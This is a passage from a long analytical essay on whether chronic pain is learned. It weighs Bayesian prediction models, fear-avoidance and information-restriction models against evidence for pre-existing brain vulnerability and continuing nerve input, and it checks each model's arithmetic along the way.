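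That conclusion affects whether this kind of pain counts as learned, because a learned state should change when experience contradicts it. In the model, the pain does change, provided that the patient can tell harmless sensations from noxious ones. A failed course of exposure therapy would therefore not rule out learning. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

The null space explains why a patient returns to their usual probability of pain after a disturbance, but not why that probability is 0.7 in one person and 0.2 in another. The healthy observer also has a null space. If pain continues with probability 0.3 and begins with probability 0.175, the observer always drifts back to a 20% probability of pain.

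### Expectations that reinforce themselves

The best evidence that people can hold on to a false expectation of pain comes from experiments with brief heat. In 2018 Marieke Jepma, Tor Wager and colleagues used pictures of thermometers to teach volunteers to associate one symbol with low heat and another with high heat. They then applied painful heat that was unrelated to the symbol shown before it. Neuroscience News' *Pain Can Be A Self Fulfilling Prophecy* (2018) reports that the 34 people scanned felt more pain after the "high" symbol regardless of the actual heat, and that brain regions involved in generating pain responded more strongly. The expectation persisted through an hour of contrary experience. When the heat after a "high" symbol was worse than they expected, they raised their expectations, but when it was milder they often left them unchanged.

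In the University of Amsterdam's *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018), Jepma drew a parallel with a patient recovering from surgery who expects walking to hurt. If it doesn't, the patient may dismiss the painless walk as a coincidence and fail to notice that they are getting better.

Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, repeated the test with a weaker cue and more people. Before each heat stimulus, their 111 participants saw ten dots that supposedly showed how earlier participants had rated it. The dots were random, with a high or low average that was unrelated to the temperature (48, 49 or 50 °C). Participants rated the heat as more painful after dots with a high average, even though nobody had trained them to trust the dots. The effect shrank a little over three days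 and up to 72 trials but remained substantial. Wager is an author of both studies, so this is not a fully independent replication.

The study also measured the two processes that could sustain a false expectation. The first is biased perception, in which the expectation pulls the pain towards itself:

pain = w × expectation + (1 − w) × stimulus

The average weight on expectation, w, was 0.21 in the pain task, so the heat counted for nearly four times as much as the expectation. Suppose someone expects pain of 60 and the heat alone would cause pain of 50. They feel 52.1, and the prediction error is −7.9 instead of −10. The error still corrects the expectation, but about a fifth more slowly than if expectation had no effect on pain.

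The second process is confirmation bias. Participants learned more from errors that agreed with the cue than from errors that contradicted it. Suppose, for illustration, that the stimulus alternates at random between 40 and 60, and a person learns from confirming errors at a rate of 0.6 and from contradicting errors at 0.2. After high cues the expectation settles at about 55, where the upward and downward corrections cancel out, since 0.6 × 5 = 0.2 × 15. After low cues it settles at about 45. The person can go on indefinitely expecting 10 points more pain after high cues than after low ones, even though the heat is the same on average.

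Confirmation bias can keep an expectation too high only if the stimulus varies. If the stimulus were always 50, every error after a high cue would eventually lower the expectation, and even a slow learner would reach 50. Back pain often comes and goes, and if bad days keep occurring at random, the bias can keep the expectation too high. If the back never sent another painful signal, the expectation should fade. And with the weight of 0.21 found in this experiment, a person who expected pain of 60 but received no painful signal would feel only about 13. An expectation with that weight could exaggerate chronic pain, but it could not produce most of it. For the theory to hold, patients must give expectations far more weight than these volunteers did.

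Other recent experiments suggest that healthy people form and revise expectations of pain roughly as the theory describes. In two earlier sets of data, pain reports had followed people's beliefs less closely the further those beliefs were from the real stimulus. *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception* (2025) reanalysed the data and found that a model in which people kept updating what each cue meant fit them best. *Statistical learning shapes pain perception and prediction independently of external cues* (2024) found that healthy volunteers learned the pattern in a sequence of painful stimuli without any cue, and weighted their predictions by how confident they were. These experiments do not show whether people with chronic pain revise their expectations less.

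### Where the chronic settings come from

The main objection to Eckert and colleagues' model is that they chose the settings that make the chronic observer keep inferring pain. An observer with a prior of 0.9 and uninformative signals will infer pain from anything. The simulation shows how such a state could persist, but not how a healthy person gets into it. The healthy observer went through 40 rounds of noxious and then harmless signals and recovered every time. Eckert and colleagues describe a patient whose settings drift after an injury, but the drift is an assumption, and they acknowledge that they cannot draw definite conclusions about the real process.

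Ramne and Sensinger (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Understanding the Impact of Prior Experiences*, call the origin of such priors an open question and try to answer part of it. In their model, pain is an estimate of the level of tissue damage over time. The next moment's pain is predicted by multiplying the current pain by a number that represents the expectation of persistence. At 0.9, pain of 8 is expected to fall to about 2.8 after ten steps, and at 0.99 only to about 7.2. In the simple version of the model, where Ramne and Sensinger set this number by hand, pain outlasted the damage when the number was close to 1 and the signals from the body were very uncertain.

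In the fuller version, the observer learns the number from its own prediction errors. Ramne and Sensinger gave some simulated observers a history of long-lasting pain and others a history of pain that passed quickly, then simulated a nerve injury, which made the signals much noisier. The first group had learned to expect pain to last and was more likely to have pain after the injury. This fits the clinical finding that people who already have persistent pain are at greater risk of nerve pain when they lose part of their nerve supply. More surprisingly, the model also predicts a higher risk for observers with no experience of pain, because they never learn that it fades. Nobody has yet established whether that is true of people.

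This is an improvement because the expectation now comes from experience. But the observer learns to expect persistent pain from pain that has already persisted, so something else must explain the first long episode. Ramne and Sensinger also set several values by hand, including how noisy the signals are and how quickly the expectations change. Nerve damage is a good reason to assume noisy signals, but many people with chronic back pain have no known nerve damage, and the model doesn't explain why their signals would have become so noisy.

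### Whether the theory can be wrong

Another concern is that a theory with adjustable priors and precisions can explain any result. Researchers can attribute one patient's pain after a harmless movement to a high prior, the next patient's lack of pain to a precise signal, and a treatment's failure after a month of success to the transition probabilities. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, make this argument about predictive processing as a whole. They show that even its more specific, hierarchical versions can accommodate phenomena that do not exist, and they conclude that it is a framework for building models rather than a theory of the mind.

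One reply is to state the assumptions in advance. *Predict this* (Samara, 2026) notes that researchers increasingly use terms such as "prior" and "precision" without making clear what they are committing themselves to, and proposes a minimum set of commitments that would make such explanations testable. Another reply is to compare models that make different predictions. *Bayesian attenuation of offset analgesia filters out random disturbances in noxious stimuli* (2025) did this with offset analgesia, the surprisingly large drop in pain that follows a small drop in heat. A rival model without Bayesian inference predicted that if rapid random fluctuations were added to the heat, their effect on pain would depend on their exact sequence. Instead, both sequences tested weakened offset analgesia similarly, as expected if the brain treated the fluctuations as noise. The weakening appeared again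 in 22 new volunteers. The result counts against that rival model, though other models without Bayesian inference might also fit it.

These replies work well in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls the heat and can separate the signal from the expectation. In chronic pain, nobody knows what the signal is. An observer with the healthy settings who receives two noxious signals in a row puts the probability of pain at 0.94, higher than the chronic observer's 0.9. A patient with a prior that is slow to change could therefore look the same as a patient with an undetected source of nociception. Eckert and colleagues call measuring the sensory input a key challenge for testing their model, and suggest using the temperature or pressure of an experimental stimulus as a stand-in. Researchers could then estimate each person's priors and signal probabilities from their pain ratings, and check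 whether the full model performs better than simpler ones. This would show how patients process a hot probe on the arm, but it would not measure the input from a painful back.

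## The view that avoidance keeps a false belief in injury alive

The simulated patient in Eckert and colleagues' model receives harmless signals from the body but fails to learn from them. A real patient who avoids moving may never receive those signals, and without that evidence may go on believing that their back is injured. This idea grew out of work on a hospital ward in the 1960s, and a mathematical model of it appeared in January 2026.

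### Rewards for pain behaviour

Wilbert Fordyce was a psychologist in the rehabilitation department of the University of Washington. In Liebeskind's *Oral History Interview with Wilbert E. Fordyce* (2001), he traces the approach to a chemist whose rheumatoid arthritis was in remission. One Thursday the chemist stayed in bed, saying that even the touch of a sleeve was unbearable. On Friday a visiting behaviourist lectured on how strongly other people's reactions can influence behaviour. The chemist was still in bed on Monday, when Fordyce and two doctors made their ward round. They looked out of the window whenever he mentioned pain, turned back when he stopped, and left after two or three minutes. The chemist got up, dressed and went to his exercises, and he never missed another session. By the next day he had worked out what they were doing, but it made no difference.

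Fordyce and a colleague, Roy Fowler, then looked for other things in a patient's day that might reward pain. When a patient exercises until it hurts and then lies down, the relief rewards stopping. Taking a painkiller whenever the pain is bad rewards the pain with the drug. So they set patients a fixed amount of exercise and gave them medication at fixed times, in a syrup that hid the dose so that they could lower it. Their first patient, who dismantled wrecked cars and had not worked for two years after one fell on him, went back to heavy work.

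This evidence was thin. Fordyce had at most three of the department's thirty beds and no control group, and said of the chemist that "we can't even claim cause and effect". His approach also concerned pain behaviour more than pain. A volume from the National Academies Press defines pain behaviour as what others can observe, such as moaning, a guarded walk or avoiding activity, and notes that it need not arise from nociception. The chemist's behaviour changed, but his arm may have hurt as much as before. Operant (or instrumental) learning could explain why someone stays in bed without explaining why they hurt.

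### Fear of movement

Fordyce's later work gave more weight to avoidance, and in 1983 Lethem and colleagues added fear and coined the term "fear-avoidance". *Fear-avoidance and its consequences in chronic musculoskeletal pain* (Vlaeyen and Linton, 2000) sets out the best-known form of the theory. Someone who hurts their back while lifting, or hears from a doctor that lifting can damage nerves, comes to fear lifting. Not lifting reduces the fear, and this negative reinforcement makes them avoid lifting again. Such avoidance is very hard to extinguish because the person never finds out that lifting is harmless.

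Avoidance can also spread. *Generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior based on de novo categorical knowledge* gives the example of someone who feels a shooting pain in one yoga pose and gives up yoga altogether, including poses that involve quite different movements.

Vlaeyen and Linton add several steps that lead back to pain. People who see pain as a sign of catastrophe become more afraid and avoid movement more. Over time they lose fitness and often become depressed, both of which may make them less able to tolerate pain. People who confront the feared movement should instead become less afraid.

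There is good evidence that patients expect too much pain and that movement corrects their expectations. In one study that Vlaeyen and Linton describe, people with chronic back pain repeatedly bent and straightened a knee at full force. They overestimated how much the first round would hurt, then corrected their expectation for the next. This supports the fear-avoidance model but fits poorly with the theory that patients' predictions resist evidence, since these patients revised theirs after a single round. In other experiments, anxious people were slower to do so. Fear also predicts what patients can do. Among 38 people with back pain, those with more fear of movement held up a 5.5 kg weight for less time (a correlation of −0.49), and fear still predicted performance after the researchers allowed for pain intensity.

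The evidence that fear makes pain last is weaker. *Physical, Psychophysical and Psychological Predictors*, a meta-analysis, pooled five studies with 1,105 people and found a small effect of fear-avoidance on later back pain (0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.49). The interval barely excludes zero, the results varied widely between studies, and some studies measured disability instead of pain. Vlaeyen and Linton found no study that directly measured the physical effects of fear-avoidance in pain patients, so the idea that avoidance worsens pain by reducing fitness was largely an assumption.

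Some patients push on despite pain instead of avoiding activity. *Avoidance and Endurance Responses to Pain Before and with Advanced Chronification* (Teichmüller, Kübler and colleagues, 2024) uses a model in which this can also help to maintain the pain. These patients get plenty of evidence about their backs, so a lack of evidence cannot explain why their pain lasts.

### Injury as something the brain has to infer

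In *Post-injury pain and behaviour*, Seymour, Crook and Chen (2023) propose a more direct route from avoidance to pain. In their account, phasic pain, such as the brief pain of touching a hot pan, teaches an animal to avoid harm. Tonic pain, the background pain that follows an injury, makes the animal rest and guard the wound while it heals. Painkillers restore normal behaviour in injured rodents, which suggests that pain helps suppress it.

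The brain must estimate whether the body is injured in order to know when to protect it. Its evidence includes signals from nociceptors (the nerve cells that detect damage), immune signals, the sight of blood and the feel of an unstable joint. In this theory, the brain's estimate of injury drives both tonic pain and protective behaviour. If the estimate stays high after the tissue has healed, the pain continues.

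Protecting an injury makes the brain's estimate of it harder to correct, because a person who rests a damaged knee cannot also find out how it copes with walking. Seymour and colleagues call this loss of evidence information restriction. They argue that the brain must also weigh the harm of wrongly assuming recovery against the harm of wrongly assuming injury. Since rest does most people little harm compared with further damage, the brain should tend to assume the injury is still there.

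Avoidance is only one of the four sources of information restriction they describe:

- Avoidance removes the chance to learn whether a movement still hurts.
- After an injury, the nervous system amplifies pain signals. The brain has to allow for this amplification, and if it does so imperfectly, it becomes less certain what the signals mean.
- Nerve damage or amputation destroys some of the channels that would report recovery.
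- A strong expectation of continuing injury reduces the weight of any evidence that does arrive.

The range makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because a patient who moves normally and still hurts could fall under any of the other three. Seymour and colleagues do offer some tests. For example, it should be possible to produce pain without nociception by using virtual reality to make the brain infer that the body is injured.

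### Learning while in pain

If tonic pain makes people inactive, it might also stop them from learning how to relieve it. Zhang, Mano and colleagues (2018), in *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning*, tested how healthy volunteers learn during such pain. A device heated each volunteer's forearm to about 44 °C and kept it there. The right choice could bring a few seconds of relief, when the temperature dropped by 13 °C. In the first experiment, 19 people chose between two buttons after seeing one of two pictures. The better button brought relief 80% of the time for one picture and 60% for the other. In the second, 23 people chose among three pictures whose chances of relief drifted between 20% and 80%, so they had to keep learning.

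The volunteers learned much as they would for any other reward. The basic prediction-error rule, with a fixed learning rate, explained their choices better than more complex models. The prediction errors calculated with this rule correlated with activity in the upper putamen, part of the striatum.

How much the heat hurt depended partly on how much there was to learn. Zhang and colleagues measured this with associability, a running average of the size of recent prediction errors:

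new associability = η × size of latest error + (1 − η) × old associability

Here η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average changes. Associability is high after a run of surprising outcomes, and volunteers rated their pain slightly lower when it was high. The average correlation between associability and pain ratings was only −0.18 in the first experiment, but the effect recurred in the second. Control alone did not reduce pain, which volunteers rated at 6.97 out of 10 when they chose the buttons and 6.91 when they passively received the same sequence of outcomes.

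The study supports the idea that people learn what to do from relief, but it tested escape from pain, not avoidance. After every choice, the volunteers either got relief or didn't, and they could learn from either outcome.

### A model of an uncertain patient

*Homeostasis after injury*, by Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, models information restriction as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices when the true state of the world is hidden. Unlike Eckert and colleagues' observer, which only inferred whether it was in pain, the agent in this model also has to act, and its actions affect what it can infer.

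The agent resembles a patient deciding whether to go out for groceries. Its body is either healthy or injured, and its belief state b is the probability it gives to being injured. It has four possible actions:

| Action | Utility if healthy | Utility if injured | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding activity | +100 | −400 | the episode ends |
| Rest | −100 | +100 | the episode ends |
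| Probing, such as a careful bend | 0 | −4 or −16 | the agent gets good evidence and chooses again |
| Idling | −0.5 or 0 | −0.5 or 0 | the agent gets poor evidence and chooses again |

The large loss for activity with an injury represents the long-term harm from further damage, and the loss for resting when healthy represents unmet needs such as food. Mahajan and colleagues ran separate simulations with each of the two costs for probing. They give the cost of idling inconsistently, as 0.5 in one place and zero in another.

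After probing or idling, the agent observes a signal o and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from b to b′. The agent does not know its true state, so it judges each action a by its expected utility:

ρ(b, a) = (1 − b) × utility if healthy + b × utility if injured

It also has to consider what each action will let it learn. The Bellman equation, the central equation of reinforcement learning, combines the two:

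V(b) = max over a of [ρ(b, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′)]

V(b) is the most the agent can expect to gain starting from belief b. The sum covers every signal the agent might observe and weights the value of each resulting belief by that signal's probability. The sum is zero for activity and rest because those actions end the episode. The discount factor γ is 1, so the agent loses nothing by waiting except the penalties for the actions it takes.

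### When activity is worth the risk

Suppose first that the agent must choose immediately between activity and rest. Activity is worth 100 − 500b and rest is worth −100 + 200b.

| Belief in injury (b) | Activity | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | −80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −60 |
| 2/7 (about 0.29) | −43 | −43 |
| 0.5 | −150 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −350 | 80 |

Activity is better only when b, the agent's belief in injury, is below 2/7. An agent with a belief of 0.4 thinks it is probably healthy but should still rest, because wrongly choosing activity leaves it 500 worse off than resting would have, while wrongly choosing rest leaves it only 200 worse off. Seymour and colleagues predicted this caution.

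The agent can do much better by finding out whether it is injured. At a belief of 0.5, the best immediate choice is rest, with an expected utility of 0. An agent that knew whether it was injured would get 100 in either case. Evidence is therefore worth up to 100, while a probe lowers expected utility by 2 (half of 4) or 8 (half of 16). This is the model's explanation for why people press a bruise or test a sore ankle even though it hurts. The possible loss from activity also means the agent needs strong evidence before resuming it. In the simulations using the probe with the smaller penalty, the agent resumed activity only when its belief in injury had fallen to zero (rounded to the nearest 0.01).

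### How much a probe reveals

The signals from a healthy body and an injured one follow two overlapping bell curves. For probing, the averages are 15 units apart and each curve has a standard deviation of 15. For idling, they are only 5 units apart and the standard deviation is 30. The average evidence in one signal, measured as the change it makes to the logarithm of the odds of injury, is

(difference between averages)² / (2 × standard deviation²)

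This gives 225 / 450 = 0.5 for a probe and 25 / 1,800 ≈ 0.014 for an idle step, so one probe provides about 36 times as much evidence.

Suppose a healed agent starts with a belief in injury of 0.5, and every signal happens to be exactly average for a healthy body:

| Number of steps | Belief after probing | Belief after idling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 36 | below 0.01 | 0.38 |
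| 100 | below 0.01 | 0.20 |

Real signals vary, and some are misleading. In a healthy body, about 31% of probes and 47% of idle steps point towards injury. An idle agent still learns, but so slowly that it may reach the 100-step limit of an episode without being sure it has healed.

### When probing costs too much

To simulate late recovery, Mahajan and colleagues gave the agent a body that had already healed and started its belief midway between the points at which it would commit to activity or rest. They ran 1,000 episodes with each cost of probing. When probing an injury cost 4, the agent probed, and its belief in injury fell quickly towards zero. When it cost 16, the agent preferred to idle. On average its belief in injury stayed high for much longer, and it chose rest more often. (Mahajan and colleagues at one point name rest as the best final choice for a healed agent, but under their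 own utilities it is activity.)

The higher cost applies only to an injured body. This agent was healthy but did not know it, so the higher cost still affected its choice. At a belief of 0.5, it expected a probe to cost 8 instead of 2. In the model, this expected cost is the phasic pain, so the belief in injury makes the probe hurt, and the pain discourages the agent from getting the evidence that would correct the belief. The agent can therefore end up resting a healthy body even though it chooses the best action given what it believes.

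The inconsistency matters because the agent's best choice depends heavily on the cost of idling. It takes 36 idle steps to match the evidence from one probe. At 0.5 per step, they cost 18, which is more than even the higher-cost probe can cost, so an agent that needs more than a little evidence should probe in both simulations. If idling is free and time is unlimited, the agent should idle in both, since idling will eventually provide all the evidence it needs. For an agent with a belief of 0.5, raising the cost of probing from 4 to 16 changes the better choice from probing to idling only if an idle step costs between about 0.06 and 0.22 (2/36 and 8/36).

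This comparison is rough because it ignores the 100-step limit and the rounding of beliefs, either of which could have produced the reported switch. But it suggests that painful movement does not automatically lead to information restriction. Waiting must also do little harm, which may be the case for someone on paid sick leave but not for someone who has to feed a family.

One clinical finding may fit the model. Some people with sciatica, pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve, also have weak muscles. Mahajan and colleagues cite studies in which these patients had better outcomes, even though weakness is a worse symptom. They suggest that regaining strength gives these patients clear evidence of recovery, which pain alone does not. They proposed this explanation after the results were known, and nobody has yet tested it against others.

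### Starting out too sure of an injury

In the model, an exaggerated prior belief in injury can also make pain last. Mahajan and colleagues again gave the agent a healed body and the probe with the smaller penalty, but started it with a stronger belief that it was injured. The closer this initial probability of injury was to 1, the longer the false belief lasted.

With average signals, an agent that starts at 0.5 needs six probes to lower its belief to 0.05, and one that starts at 0.9 needs eleven. A high prior therefore delays recovery but does not prevent it, provided the agent keeps probing. Eckert and colleagues' patient, by contrast, stayed at 0.9 because the signals carried no information.

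A prior belief in injury can do more lasting harm if it is strong enough to make the agent choose rest immediately. The episode then ends before the agent has collected any evidence, so it never learns that it was wrong. A slightly exaggerated prior can have a similar effect, because the agent starts closer to the threshold for committing to rest and a few misleading signals can be enough to reach it.

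A false belief in health also causes pain, because an injured agent that starts out nearly sure it is healthy makes many painful probes before it accepts that it is injured.

### What the model leaves out

Mahajan and colleagues describe the model as a first step and acknowledge that they chose the utilities rather arbitrarily. If the penalty for activity with an injury were 100 instead of 400, the agent would prefer activity to rest whenever its belief in an injury was below 0.5, instead of below 2/7. They have not fitted the model to patients' behaviour or brain activity, though they suggest people with a torn knee ligament as a good test case. Fitting it would require estimating how dangerous each patient thinks a movement is and how much they learn from trying it.

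The model also does not explain why a belief in injury should hurt. Mahajan and colleagues define tonic pain as proportional to b, but suggest an alternative in which it depends on V(b), the value of the agent's prospects. The two definitions differ when someone has a good chance to learn something useful, because their prospects improve at once but their belief in injury changes only when the evidence arrives. Mahajan and colleagues write that the alternative would be better if experiments showed that gathering information reduces tonic pain. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers did report slightly less pain when there was more to learn, which gives the alternative some support. But those volunteers knew exactly where their pain came from, so the experiment did not involve uncertainty about an injury.

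The model's most serious omission is healing. The agent's body stays healthy or injured throughout an episode, so the model cannot show acute pain becoming chronic. The agent also cannot expect to get better with time, as most people with a strained back do. Suppose someone is 90% sure that their back is injured, but thinks that an injured back has a 5% chance of healing each day. After 30 days without moving it or getting any new evidence, they should put the chance that it is still injured at only 19% (0.9 × 0.95³⁰). That is low enough for them to prefer activity to rest, even with the original utilities. Avoidance can therefore keep a false belief alive for years only if the person also expects injuries like theirs to heal very slowly or not at all.

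## The view that learning is not the main cause

The theories of emotional memory, prediction and avoidance all hold that something the brain learns after an injury keeps the pain going. Two rival explanations don't require this learning. Some people's brains may have put them at risk of chronic pain before the injury, and the injury only brought out that risk. Or the tissue, a nerve or the spinal cord may still be sending signals that would cause pain in anyone.

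### Brains at risk before the injury

The best-known evidence for a pre-existing vulnerability comes from Apkarian's own laboratory. In *Corticolimbic anatomical characteristics predetermine risk for chronic pain*, Vachon-Presseau, Tétreault and colleagues (2016) followed people with subacute back pain for three years as they either recovered or developed chronic pain. They compared the patients' white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. Patients whose pain persisted had different connections from those who recovered in the corticolimbic system, which includes the medial prefrontal cortex, accumbens, amygdala and hippocampus. The two groups did not differ in this way in the circuits usually associated with pain.

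The corticolimbic connections formed three networks. The first joined the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex to the amygdala and accumbens, the second joined the lower part to the amygdala, and the third joined the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, to the amygdala and hippocampus. Patients with more connections in the first network, both white matter and functional, were more likely to have lasting pain. A smaller amygdala was a separate risk factor. Together these measures accounted for 60% of the variance in pain persistence.

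Opioid gene variants and negative mood contributed to the risk only indirectly, because they were related to brain anatomy, which was related to lasting pain. Northwestern University's *Unlocking the Brain's Role in Pain* reports that patients with lasting pain also had a smaller hippocampus than recovered patients or healthy people. Moss (2020) reports in *Psychotherapy in pain management* that the volumes of the accumbens and thalamus did not differ.

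A figure of 60% is very high for a brain scan, and there are reasons to be careful with it. Northwestern University describes 159 patients followed for three years, while Scientific American's *The Chronification of Pain* gives 39. The larger number probably counts everyone who enrolled and the smaller one those who stayed to the end. The 60% also describes the patients whose own scans supplied the measures, and such figures usually fall when researchers apply the same measures to new people. (A later study, *A multisite validation of brain white matter pathways of resilience*, found its predictor in a different white-matter tract.)

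### Whether the risk came before the pain

Vachon-Presseau first scanned the patients when they already had subacute back pain, which in the same laboratory's study by Hashmi and colleagues meant about nine weeks after onset. The anatomical differences stayed the same for three years, so Vachon-Presseau inferred that they were there before the pain and were "presumably hardwired". Scientific American wrote that the network was more densely connected "even before the onset of back pain", but nobody had scanned these patients that early.

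If pain shrinks the amygdala, three more years of pain should have shrunk it further. Other research also suggests that any such shrinkage is slow. In *Influence of chronic pain on regional brain volume reduction*, Nakamura, Shibata and colleagues (2025) scanned 766 Japanese people aged 65 or older twice, five years apart. The amygdala shrank by 4.7% in those who had chronic pain at the start and by 4.0% in the others. At that rate, nine weeks of pain would make a difference of less than 0.03 percentage points, far too little to see on a scan. More generally, Grodem (2026) reports in *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life* that differences in brain volume between people under 60 almost exclusively reflect stable differences, not different rates of change.

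Stability after the ninth week does not rule out a change during the first nine weeks, when the pain was new and the brain may have changed faster than it does in a retired person with knee pain. Grodem's model describes how brains change over adult life, not how they respond to an injury. The network's functional connectivity was not stable, since Moss reports that the difference had gone by the third year. If a small amygdala puts people at risk, people with chronic pain should also have had smaller amygdalas at the first scan than people without it, but Nakamura and colleagues found that they were not significantly smaller.

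The genetic result is better evidence about timing because people have their gene variants from conception. If some variants lead to anatomy that raises the risk of chronic pain, part of that anatomy must predate the pain. The finding on mood is harder to interpret because mood may be a lifelong trait that goes with a certain anatomy, or weeks of back pain may have worsened it.

Scans taken before the pain begins avoid these difficulties. *Reduced Cortical Surface Area in the Frontal Operculum* (2025) tested which of 1,325 measures of brain structure predicted later chronic pain in about 5,750 members of UK Biobank, a large British health study. Only three did, and all three were versions of the same measure, the surface area of the frontal operculum, a part of the cortex towards the side of the frontal lobe. People with a smaller area were at higher risk, and a genetic analysis suggested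 that the relationship was causal.

Some brains do differ before chronic pain begins, but this was not the difference that Vachon-Presseau and colleagues found, and no regional volume predicted chronic pain. The effect was also tiny. In a sample of this size, the reported test statistics (around 4) correspond to about 0.3% of the variance, compared with 60% in the back pain study. The comparison is not quite fair, because the UK Biobank study was about who in the general population would develop any chronic pain, not who would fail to recover from a back injury. The UK Biobank researchers also did not measure white-matter connections, so the network with the accumbens remains untested in people who are not yet in pain. "Predetermined" is therefore too strong a word, because the 2016 study could not show that the anatomy came first, although it may well have.

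### Nerves that keep firing

The case that chronic pain depends on continuing input from the nerves starts with experiments that numb a nerve to see whether the pain stops. IASP's *A Sore Spot* describes two such studies from 2014. In the first, Haroutounian and colleagues injected local anaesthetic around a peripheral nerve in 14 patients with long-standing pain from a nerve injury or from polyneuropathy, a disease of many nerves at once. The ongoing pain stopped completely in all 14. To check whether the drug was acting on the brain through the bloodstream, the researchers also injected it into a vein. This raised the drug's level in the blood to 8.5 times that from the nerve injection but had only a small effect on the pain.

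There was no placebo group, although total relief in every patient would be an extraordinary placebo response. The result counts against the 2008 version of the emotional-memory theory, in which pain could persist without any signal from the body. It is also hard to explain with the precision formula. If a nerve block brings K close to zero, as Lersch and colleagues suggest, what patients feel should move towards what they expect, and a patient who expects pain of 7 should still feel 7. A defender of the formula could reply that patients expect an anaesthetic to work, or that a numb leg is itself strong evidence.

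The second study, by Vaso and colleagues, concerned phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb they have lost and which seems a strong candidate for pain made by the brain alone. The researchers injected anaesthetic into the fluid around the spinal cord or into the openings where nerves leave the spine. In 27 of 28 people who had lost a leg, phantom pain fell by more than 75%. They traced the signals to the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of nerve cell bodies beside the spinal cord that can fire on their own after an amputation.

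Blocks further down the limb often work less well. *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand* notes that local anaesthesia does not always end phantom pain, and gives two reasons. The thinnest pain fibres are difficult to block fully, and a block in the stump cannot reach signals that start in the dorsal root ganglia. Both are plausible, but they let researchers keep the input theory when a block fails, much as adjusting the prior lets them keep a prediction theory when a treatment fails.

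Neurons in the spinal cord can also become over-responsive (spinal sensitization) and amplify signals on their way to the brain. *K+ Channels in Primary Afferents and Their Role in Nerve Injury-Induced Pain* attributes spinal sensitization after a nerve injury to spontaneous firing in the damaged nerve. If so, the spinal change would depend on continuing input too.

When a nerve block relieves chronic pain, it shows that the pain depends on signals from the nerve, but those signals may not be enough to cause it on their own. Baliki and Apkarian propose that chronic pain involves a lowered threshold for turning nerve signals into pain, and a block would bring relief in that case too. Neither nerve-block study tested whether the patients' nerve signals would hurt a healthy person.

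### What happens after joint replacement

Hip replacement removes the source of the pain permanently, unlike a nerve block, which lasts for hours. Rodriguez-Raecke, Niemeier and colleagues (2013), in *Structural Brain Changes in Chronic Pain Reflect Probably Neither Damage Nor Atrophy*, studied 20 people whose arthritic hips had hurt for between one and 33 years, seven on average. Their pain averaged 65.5 out of 100 before surgery. Immediately afterward, they had no hip pain apart from some soreness from the operation. If the pain had been a memory that had to be extinguished, it should have taken many painless steps to fade.

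These patients had successful surgery, so their results don't show how often surgery succeeds. Rodriguez-Raecke and colleagues cite a figure of 88% of people being regularly free of pain after a hip replacement. Learning might explain why some of the others still have pain, but so might nerve damage from the surgery.

The researchers also scanned the 20 patients before surgery and three times in the year after it. Before surgery, the patients had less grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies) than 20 healthy people in the anterior cingulate cortex, the insula and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Grey matter increased in several of these areas once the patients were free of pain, and the researchers concluded that the pain had caused the deficit, rather than the reverse.

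The evidence that brain structure recovers is much weaker than the evidence that the pain stops. The reversal was only partial, and the comparison with healthy people gave the same result after a year as it had before surgery. Grey matter also grew in areas that control movement, so some of the change may reflect people walking normally again. The researchers did not correct for testing the whole brain. *Grey matter volume reduction in the cerebellum of hip osteoarthritis patients* (2026) made that correction and found no change in 21 patients scanned an average of 112 days apart, although all had improved markedly.

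Findings on the hippocampus also conflict. It lost grey matter after successful hip surgery in one study, and after disc surgery for back pain and sciatica in another, *Changes in gray matter volume after microsurgical lumbar discectomy*. Relief from pain was therefore associated with a smaller hippocampus in these two studies, whereas Vachon-Presseau and colleagues found a smaller hippocampus in people with lasting pain.

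### How learning theorists can reply

One obvious reply to the argument from vulnerability is that the vulnerability people have before an injury is a tendency to learn. The regions in the risky network all take part in learning, and the path to chronic pain that Baliki and Apkarian describe begins with predisposition. The prediction-error rule shows why predisposition and learning are compatible. Suppose two people with the same injury each make three painful bends with an outcome of −10. The person with a learning rate of 0.5 reaches an expected value of −8.75, and the person with a rate of 0.1 reaches −2.71. The learning rate, a fixed trait, explains all of the difference, yet both expectations are learned. A brain measure could therefore account for 60% of the variance, or even all of it, without counting against learning.

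The same arithmetic shows a problem with the reply. After three painless bends, the fast learner is back to −1.09 and the slow learner only to −1.98, so someone who simply learns quickly should also recover quickly. For the reply to work, vulnerable people must learn quickly from pain and slowly from its absence, and a dense network on a scan does not show whether they do.

Some evidence suggests that people differ in stable ways in how they respond to prolonged pain. In healthy people, *Stable individual differences in habituation and sensitization to prolonged painful stimulation* (2025) linked habituation, in which pain fades as the stimulus continues, to increasing activity in the amygdala and the front of the hippocampus. The study suggests that people who habituate are best able to recover from pain before it becomes chronic. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it would require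 following people through an injury.

Learning theorists can accept that continuing input from the body sustains pain in some conditions and still argue that learning is the main cause in others. The patients in the nerve-block and joint-replacement studies all had a known source of pain, whether a damaged nerve, an amputation or a worn-out hip. *Auditory Hyperresponsivity in Chronic Back Pain* (Panzel, 2026) notes that in most cases of chronic back pain, no peripheral cause can be identified. It also finds that people with chronic back pain respond more strongly to sound, with brain mechanisms that overlap with those in fibromyalgia. It is not obvious why a signal from a disc or a muscle would make sounds unpleasant.

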